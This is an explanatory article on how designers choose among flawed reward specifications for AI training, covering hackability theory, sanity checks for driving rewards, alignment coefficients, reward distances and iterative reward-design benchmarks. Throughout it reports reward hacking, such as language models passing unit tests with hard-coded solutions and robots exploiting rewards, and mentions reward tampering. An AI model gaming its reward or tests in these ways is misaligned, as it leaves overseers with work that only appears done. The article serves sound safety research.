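# Choosing among imperfect reward specifications for AI systems

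## What a reward specification is, and why every candidate has faults

A reward specification is the part of an AI system's training that determines which behaviour scores higher. It is used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a number for the results (the reward) and shifts towards whatever earned more. Training produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each action or output in each situation. Designers write the specification, not the policy. Training adjusts the policy to score well on the specification, so any gap between what the designers wrote and what they wanted can show up in the system's behaviour.

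Suppose, for example, that the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner reward it for the weight of dirt it picks up. Its owner wants a clean floor, but that is harder to measure. Early in training, the runs that score higher mostly clean better too, since a robot that keeps bumping into walls picks up very little. Then in one run the robot happens to tip out its dustbin and collect the same dirt again. That run scores higher, so training makes tipping more likely, and after enough rounds the robot spends its time emptying and refilling itself. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by Russell and Norvig (1995), describes a similar agent that carries in a load of dirt every morning and quickly cleans it up.

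The makers can try a different rule. One option, in course slides from the University of Washington (2022), is a large penalty for dumping dirt and a small one for moving. Another, in slides from Drake University, is one point per clean square at each time step, minus one per move. Each of these specifications is a candidate, and each has its own fault. A penalty for dumping works only if the robot's sensors can tell dumped dirt from dirt that was already there. Under the clean-square rule, a robot near the end of its shift loses more points by crossing the room than it can earn by cleaning one last square, so it leaves the square dirty. None of the rules mentions the vase on the floor by the sofa. The true objective, which is what the makers want, includes the vase, the cat and many other things that nobody has thought to write down, so no candidate states it completely.

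### Three forms of specification

The vacuum rules are coded reward functions, meaning that a program computes the score from things it can measure. For language models, the coded reward is typically a checker, such as unit tests (small programs that run code and compare its output with the right answer). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that such checks are objective but narrow. A checker that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions language models that passed unit tests with trivial or hard-coded solutions when the designers wanted code that worked in general.

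Where no program can measure quality, designers can learn the reward from people. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, trains on those choices to give every response a number, so that a bigger gap between two numbers means a higher probability that people would pick the higher-scored response. The system then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

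where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The faults come from whatever the preferred responses had in common besides quality. If people tended to pick answers with an authoritative tone or neat formatting, then tone and formatting earn reward whether or not the answer is right.

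Designers can also write rules in ordinary prose and have a grader, usually another language model, score outputs against them. Prose rules can cover things that no program measures. But the reward then depends on how the grader interprets the rules. As Wang and colleagues note of AI judges in general, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, which training can exploit.

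Researchers call a specification that stands in for the true objective a proxy. Coded functions, reward models and graders all reduce many considerations to one number, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score.

### Why better design does not remove the faults

The current discussion of the problem among researchers goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and traced one group of accidents to a wrong objective function. Maximising such a function does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, so more training does not prevent the harm. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster, or closes its eyes to earn its reward for seeing no messes.

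They listed six sources of trouble:

- The robot can confirm that the office is clean only through imperfect sensors, so the reward attaches to what it sees.
- A more complicated system offers more bugs and more strategies for exploiting them.
- A reward that refers to an abstract concept may need a learned model to recognise the concept, and learned models go wrong on unusual inputs.
- A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law). Bleach consumption goes with clean offices until bleach earns the reward, and then the robot pours it down the drain.
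- Some rewards feed on themselves, as when an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable system could tamper with it.

Amodei and colleagues argued that the same general causes keep producing bad objectives, so they rejected the view that each is one designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing the right objective. They also conceded that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 the faults might not occur, or that developers could correct them in testing without much harm. The list does not prove that every candidate is faulty. In chess, "win" is about as close to the true objective as a specification gets, though the last item, tampering, still applies. A faultless candidate is less plausible for tasks less like chess.

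Reward hacking means scoring well on the specification while failing the true objective. This broad definition includes the broken vase, which Amodei and colleagues classed separately as a side effect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases by where the flaw lies. If the scoring itself is wrong, the designers have to change what they reward. If the scoring is reasonable but a glitch in the training environment lets the system bypass the task, they have to fix the environment. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the scoring and the environment together define the task.

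### Unacceptable and merely imperfect behaviour

The robot vacuum cleaner fails if it leaves a corner dusty or breaks a vase, but its makers would ship a robot that occasionally misses a square and would not ship one that breaks things. Behaviour is unacceptable if it falls below a minimum standard that the designers have set, and merely imperfect if it meets that standard but could still be better.

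Without a line below which outcomes are unacceptable, the makers of an AI system can train on each candidate, estimate how good the resulting policy is on average, and take the best. An invented example shows how such a line changes the choice. A robot trained on candidate A keeps 95% of the floor clean and breaks something in one shift out of 200. A robot trained on candidate B keeps 85% clean and pushes dirt under a rug in one shift out of 20. If the makers will accept neither breakages nor hidden dirt, A's ten-point lead in cleanliness does little to decide between them. The makers have to ask whether a breakage is ten times worse than a heap under the rug, since it happens a tenth as often, and whether the owner would find the heap before it did any damage. If another candidate produced nothing below the line, they could discard A and B and go back to comparing averages, but the choice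 is hard when every candidate produces something below it.

To draw a line, the designers only have to recognise behaviour they would refuse, without saying how many square metres of clean floor would make up for it. They could do without the line by assigning the vase a value, including it in the average, and maximising as before, but only if they could value every fault correctly. A complete list of correct values is the true objective, which they don't have. The designers cannot use the line alone to rank two candidates that both fall below it, so they have to compare the faults themselves.

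### Hackable pairs of rewards

It would be convenient to find a proxy that leaves things out but never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy can exist. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

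J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, the pair is *hackable* when some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so a change that leaves either value the same does not make the pair hackable.

A reward function is *trivial* on Π if every policy in Π has the same value under it. Two reward functions are *equivalent* on Π if they put the policies in the same order. Neither case is interesting, because a trivial reward can never reverse another reward's ordering of two policies, and a proxy equivalent to the true reward ranks the policies correctly.

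Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 for each room cleaned, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

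Now suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy doesn't reverse the true ranking of any two. A policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, and the other policy can at most make up that difference by cleaning the kitchen, which gives a tie in true reward. Reversals become possible once the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day scores an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

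Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions that are non-trivial on the set of all stationary policies are always hackable there unless they are equivalent. A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and the set includes stochastic policies, which leave some actions to chance. In their abstract, they write that two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant, but this omits the equivalent pairs that the theorem allows.

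The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted count of how often the policy takes action a in state s. Treat these counts as coordinates, and each reward function becomes a direction of ascent. If two directions differ, some small step goes up along one and down along the other, and any set of policies with volume has room for that step. Looking only at policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set has volume too.

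### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the kitchen example, the proxy gives no reward for dropping the kitchen, so training could raise the attic from nine days to ten and leave the kitchen as it was. A small battery could force the robot to trade one room for the other. Their definition also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy, even though training is unlikely ever to find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

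Experiments support the same conclusion. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who found that optimising proxies they had built by hand led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates on one tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning. One pair of related models is weak evidence about causes, and the survey presents it as only suggestive. Still, the rates differ by a factor of more than twenty, which is a good reason to measure exploit rates rather than argue from the theorem.

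Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so a set of only two policies allows no such partner. Two non-trivial rewards either agree on which policy is better, which makes them equivalent, or disagree, which makes them hackable. An exception therefore needs at least three policies, and the eight-policy house is one example.

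This result is of limited help to a designer. It guarantees that some safe partner exists, but finding it requires knowledge of the true reward, and a language model that samples its words has a stochastic policy anyway. After training, however, a designer does face a finite set, the few policies that training produced. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the best policy under a repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are not hackable on that set. Moving from the reference policy to the new one therefore cannot lower the true value. This guarantee is much weaker than safety across all policies, but it may be all that a designer needs.

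The definition also ignores the size of a reversal, so a pair is hackable whether the loss in true value is tiny or large. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only when the two policies' true values differ by more than some ε. This threshold is similar to the designers' line but not the same, since ε applies to the difference between two policies' true values, and policies on opposite sides of the line may have nearly equal true values.

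### Three criteria and the order of work

If every realistic candidate is exploitable in principle, the choice among them depends on the frequency, severity and detectability of the failures their faults cause in practice. Frequency is the share of uses, under a stated mix of inputs, in which a given failure occurs. Severity is how much harm the failure does when it occurs. Detectability is the probability that somebody notices the failure early enough to prevent or undo the harm. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such faults often go undetected inside larger systems.

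Designers work roughly from the steps that take the least effort to those that take the most. They check the candidate specifications on paper, train a system on each one that passes, and then look for failures. They use specification tests to check whether behaviour that satisfies the specification is what they want, and red-teaming to search deliberately for inputs or situations in which the system behaves unacceptably. They estimate how often each failure occurs, then how severe it is, then how easily it can be detected. After that, they apply a rule for choosing when the criteria disagree, though they may still decide to combine the candidates, constrain them or reject them all.

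## Checking a reward function before any training

A reward function can score any run that designers can describe, even one that no system has made, so they can test it on paper before training. They write out a few runs, add up the reward each would earn, and check whether the totals rank the runs as a person would. Researchers call a run's whole sequence of situations and actions a trajectory, and its total reward the return. Designers can also test a learned reward model before training by having it score two responses, though nobody can read a neural network's terms the way they can read a formula.

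### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Knox and colleagues reconstructed the reward functions of ten papers in detail, largely by writing to the people who had designed them.

One check is to look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of its outcome. Designers add such terms, known as reward shaping, because the outcome of a drive is known only at the end, which gives the learning algorithm little feedback. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this, with rewards for overtaking, for keeping to the centre of the lane, or for steering straight at all times. Each of these behaviours is wrong on some roads. Likewise, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from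 moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping are provably harmless, but eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that it was harmless.

Designers can check a reward function for wrong rankings in three ways. They can take two trajectories where everybody would agree which is better and compute which has the higher return. They can work out how large a risk of disaster the reward function allows in exchange for success. They can also look for loopholes, such as a car that drives in circles and collects the reward for progress on every lap. Designers usually discover loopholes only in a trained system, but they can easily test a suspected one by writing out a trajectory with the bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two returns.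 If the bad version scores higher, the loophole is probably real.

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the four checks above as a flaw in the reward function, and failure on any of the four below as a warning. A term may be missing, as when a reward for progress has no term for passenger comfort and allows violent acceleration. Two terms may count the same harm, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both count a dented bumper. The designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error, which can fit it to one learning algorithm. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards this way. The published description may leave out something that changes the problem, such as the discount factor or the rule for ending a run. Only one of the ten papers gave all of these details.

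The simplest ranking check produced the most alarming result. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) Here are four of the nine, with the returns that Knox and colleagues estimated:

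| Task and penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turn at an intersection, 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the top row each metre of progress earns 1 point, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the points for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In the next row, a car doing 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the crash penalty of 100 in less than a fifth of a second. On the roundabout, the car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so standing still for ten seconds loses as many points as a collision. The estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but in the three rows where crashing scores higher, the gaps are too wide for other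 reasonable assumptions to close.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for a car stuck behind an obstacle, which may lose more reward by waiting than by driving into it. They trace it partly to how designers combine reward terms. Most of the driving rewards in their review add the terms up, which gives safety no priority over progress. A flat collision penalty is also the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

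### How much risk a reward function allows

The intersection reward in the table ranks a crash below staying parked, so it passes the ranking check. But a certain crash is an easy case, and a real car faces some probability of crashing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with simple numbers. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an average return of

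0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4,

so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. To find the crash probability p at which driving and parking come out equal, set the average return of driving to the return of parking:

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, which gives p = 1/6.

The indifference point is one crash in every six trips, and driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less often than that. Someone who takes the car to work and back would crash every three days on average at the indifference point, which no commuter would accept.

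These numbers are invented, but the intersection reward gives almost the same answer. Its returns are 0.8, −1 and −10.1, so 0.8(1 − p) − 10.1p = −1, which gives p = 0.165. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into distances and compared them with human accident records. The most cautious of the nine reward functions has its indifference point at about one kilometre per collision. They roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far per collision, so none of the nine requires driving even as safe as theirs.

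A system trained on these rewards won't necessarily drive that badly, since arriving safely still scores highest. The problem arises when driving less safely earns points in another way. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a crash scores 60 points less than a success, so one extra crash in every hundred trips lowers the average score by 0.6 points per trip. If the reward also included a bonus for speed, a faster driving style that caused the extra crash would still raise the average score if it earned more than 0.6 extra points per trip.

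Designers can also start from the crash risk they would accept and calculate the penalty from it. If success earns 10 and parking earns 0, driving and parking have the same expected reward at crash probability q when the crash penalty is 10(1 − q)/q. If trips are 10 km long and the designers want at most one collision in 100,000 km, q is 1/10,000 and the penalty should be about 100,000 rather than 50.

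One objection is that such a penalty may stop the system from learning to drive at all. A beginner crashes constantly, so staying parked may in fact score higher than driving at its current skill level, and the system may never learn to do anything else. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. Either method would let the designers keep the penalty they believe is right instead of weakening it to make training easier.

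### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With more than a handful of trajectories, it helps to have one number for how well a reward function agrees with a person. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or mixtures of trajectories such as the car that crashes one time in ten. The reward function ranks the same set by average return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

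(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. (Statisticians know the formula as Kendall's tau-b.)

In the driving example, the reward function ranks the successful drive first, followed by the 90% gamble, the parked car and the crash. A person would probably rank the parked car above the gamble and otherwise keep the same order. The four items form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

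A useful score should not change when designers add harmless shaping. The standard kind, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s, such as minus the distance to the destination, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so in an endless run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. If two trajectories start in the same place, shaping shifts both returns by the same amount and can't change their order. Muslimani and colleagues proved that the coefficient is unaffected by every such shaping if and only if the trajectories within each compared pair share the same distribution of starting situations. The guarantee doesn't cover comparing a drive that starts in a garage with one that starts on a motorway, because Φ may differ between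 them.

#### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. They used a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners, where an agent tries to spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better fitted the expert's preferences. Sometimes they saw only the reward functions, sometimes also the coefficient for each, and sometimes a plot of the two rankings as well.

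The researchers trained agents on every reward function and counted a choice as correct if it led to better performance than the alternative. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the plot added. The paper describes the improvement as 41%, relative to the lower figure. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot. Without help, more than half of participants did no better than guessing, although three got every choice right.

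The result probably overstates how well the method works. The "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that decided which choices were correct, so participants were in effect getting hints computed from the true objective. Real experts make mistakes, and the study didn't count the time they would need to rank trajectories. The task was tiny, and the participants only had to choose between finished reward functions.

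*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems. In the study, 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. They saw 15 pairs of video clips from a set of 148 pairs that one of the researchers had judged by eye. After every change of weights, all participants saw the clips' returns and could check each pair for themselves, but only six also saw the coefficient. Craft trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the five people in the control group. The six also reported about 30% less workload.

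The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), but the groups are very small. With five people in the control group, its standard error of 20 percentage points is consistent with one reward function that nearly always worked and four that almost never did, in which case one more success would have doubled the group's average. The coefficient also didn't save much work. Participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

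The researchers then automated the tuning with Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so a learning algorithm can adjust the weights to raise the score. In Lunar Lander, the resulting rewards led to landings on the pad in 70% of trials, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from preferences, a difference that could be chance. The simulation's built-in reward led to landings on the pad in every trial. The smooth function levels off for large differences in return, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has almost no influence on the weights. Muslimani and colleagues regard this as an advantage because such pairs are often labelling errors. But the method could also ignore a correct label if the reward ranked a crash far above a parked car.

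### Distances between reward functions

If the designers had the true reward function, they could measure how far each candidate was from it, but subtracting one function's rewards from the other's would mislead them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant produces a huge difference without changing how the function ranks policies. They also note that a function with very small rewards is almost equal to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

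Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoided this with a measure they named EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first replaces each reward function R with a standard version that contains no potential-based shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are a situation, an action and the next situation, and their capitals are random draws. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the first term, the term γR(s′, A, S′) subtracts it, and Φ(s) cancels in the same way. EPIC then samples many transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

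EPIC can catch errors that the training environment hides from someone watching a trained system. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. A trained agent goes to A, so its behavior looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret, the value lost by using the policy that is best under one reward when the other reward is the true one. Regret is at most

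16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward, and K says how much more often the best policies make any transition than the coverage distribution samples it. The limit can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.99, K could be as high as 40,000, and the distance would then be multiplied by 64 million. At that size a small distance is encouraging evidence and not much of a guarantee.

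Later measures address some of EPIC's weaknesses. EPIC's random draws can include transitions that never occur, such as a car jumping across town, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate for transitions outside their training data. Its proposed measure, DARD, uses what is known about how the environment behaves, as does STARC. Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC bounds worst-case regret from both sides, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one means that some choice of policies would lose a lot. EPIC can't provide both guarantees because it ignores the environment. For example, if every action led to a random place, all policies would be equally good and no error in the reward would matter. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases where only a few transitions are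 available.

None of this helps much with choosing a candidate, because designers who knew the true reward would train on it. Gleave and colleagues concede that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters, on the grounds that several methods arrived at similar answers. That is weak evidence if the methods shared the same data, since a bias in the data would skew them all in the same direction. It seems safer to use the comparison to find candidates that are almost no distance apart, since the choice between them probably matters little and the designers can skip a training run.

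### Comparisons that nobody made

A candidate can pass every comparison on a list and still be dangerous. Suppose the designers in the driving example respond to the score of 0.67 by raising the crash penalty from 50 to 100. The gamble with 10% crashes now returns −1 and ranks below the parked car, so all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. But the indifference point has only moved from one crash in six trips to one in eleven. A car that crashes on one trip in twenty, which isn't on the list, returns 4.5 and still outranks the parked car.

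The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. If the correct ranking, from best to worst, is a smooth arrival, a slightly jerky arrival, a parked car and a crash, a reward function that swaps the two arrivals scores 0.67, and so does one that swaps the parked car and the crash. Knox and colleagues note that designers can't tell from a misranked pair how serious the flaw is, unless people strongly prefer one of the two trajectories. Designers who have set a threshold for unacceptable behaviour can reject or repair any candidate that ranks an unacceptable trajectory above a clearly acceptable one, whatever its overall score. Distance measures account for the size of an error, but they derive it from the true reward, and a transition that the coverage distribution never samples may not affect the result.

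Longer lists help if the trajectories are varied. In the grid task, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. The variety came from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so the check still required some training. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general framework for validating driving rewards apart from the checks of Knox and colleagues, and they doubt that anyone can search for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest starting with programs that automatically generate critical traffic situations. Someone checking a reward function on paper has to think of a behaviour, such as a robot vacuum cleaner tipping out its own dustbin, before comparing it with cleaning, but a training run may produce that behaviour without anybody having thought of it.

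## Training a system on each candidate and comparing the results

The most direct way to find out what a candidate rewards is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Designers write one or more reward functions, train a policy on each, evaluate the behaviour, revise the best candidate and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this loop and the recent practice of using a language model for much of it. The language model receives a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes reward functions as short Python programs.

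One run from that study shows how widely candidates can differ. A program called Eureka had a language model write eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the checks for faulty code. Eureka trained a policy on each one for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of trials, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the language model a record of how its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The language model then wrote a revised version for the next round.

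Checks before training don't necessarily rule out many candidates. In some of their other experiments, the researchers required each candidate to reward an expert's run more than a random policy's, and this rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. A reward function can score a finished press higher than random waving and still give the arm no useful guidance on how to get from one to the other.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

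The study introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of the loop in shared code to make comparisons fair. It covers 21 tasks in four suites: Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid that walks and crawls). The researchers compared six published methods. Five trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. The sixth, CARD, trained only four, and the researchers ran it on only two suites.

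The REvolve method did best overall and lost only on HumanoidBench, to RDA. No other method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers had expected given that it used about a tenth as much training. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers suspect this is because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjusted the weights.

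They then tested 30 design choices, such as showing the language model the simulator's source code, by adding each one to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a history of four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring candidates by task success
- testing the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward at any point in training, instead of the final version

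With 30 comparisons and 95% intervals, about one choice would look helpful by chance even if none of them worked, so one of these four may be a false positive.

The researchers also combined five simple choices with RDA, which ranks candidates by having an AI model look at images of the trained policy. This combination beat every earlier method except REvolve. When they replaced the AI model's ratings with the reward function supplied with each simulator (the reference reward), or with task success in Meta-World, the same combination came first. Only the ranking score differed between the two versions, so the choice of score matters a good deal, though a better score is useful only if it measures what the designers want.

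### Comparing the scores with human ratings

To check the scores, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated each clip for completion, meaning whether the robot had done the task. Outside MuJoCo, they also rated naturalness, meaning whether it had done the task the way they expected. The table gives the average score and completion rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between them.

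| Suite | Clips | Benchmark score | Human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because they often couldn't see whether the robot's tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, they were harsher because the reference reward gave points for upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking.

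Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The robots flailed as they moved forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these earned about as much. The fault therefore lies in the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

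An Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax score that represents the patient's preferences. Designers would benefit from keeping at least one such score out of the selection process, because a search may exploit the scores it optimises. Video alone is a poor substitute when the harm comes from a force that isn't visible.

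Two raters are enough to show that a high score can go with bad behaviour, because one clear example proves it and anybody can check the hopping program. But two people who worked on the paper and knew the study's purpose can't establish how people in general would judge the clips. On the clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, and the naturalness figure is based on just 17 clips. The ratings also don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores and only two tasks came from HumanoidBench.

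The study's results also suggest a problem with using an AI judge to rank candidates. On high-scoring policies, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice as much as on weaker ones. Human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on both groups. The benchmark score isn't the true objective, so some of the judge's disagreement may be justified. But if the disagreement is mostly error, the judge is least reliable when designers must choose among several good candidates.

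### Fitting a reward to one learning algorithm

Knox and colleagues found driving teams designing rewards by trial and error, usually by starting with a weighted sum and changing its weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. In 2021 they knew of no research on the consequences of this practice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines those consequences, including two forms of misdesign, overfitting and invalid task specifications. An overfitted reward works well with the algorithm its designers used to tune it but less well with others. An invalid specification gives its highest score to something other than the task.

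Both faults can occur together. Suppose designers give a robot arm 1 point for every step it spends near a button and 50 points for pressing it, which ends the run. A run lasts at most 500 steps. One learning algorithm produces jerky movements, so the arm bumps into the button about 20 steps after getting close and earns about 70 points. The designers see a high success rate and keep the reward. A better algorithm learns to hold the arm still beside the button, earning nearly 500 points without pressing the button.

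A weak algorithm can also make a decent reward look bad. The BIRD experiments on Meta-World used a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one solved several tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hid the differences between candidates. The reward that scored 0% in the button-pressing run might therefore have worked with another algorithm or with more than a million training steps.

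There is some further evidence that the loop adapts rewards to the learner. The researchers used EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions developed by Gleave and colleagues, to compare each round's best candidate with the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the search improved the trained policy "without recovering the reference reward". This is what one would expect if revisions mainly made the reward easier to learn from. It doesn't prove overfitting, because the reference reward has its own faults and quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A more direct test would be to retrain the best few candidates with a different algorithm and see whether their ranking changes.

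### Stronger optimisation can change the ranking

The arm that learned to hover did worse at the task despite having a better learning algorithm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine flawed rewards, along with a true reward for each, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on the flawed ones. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward.

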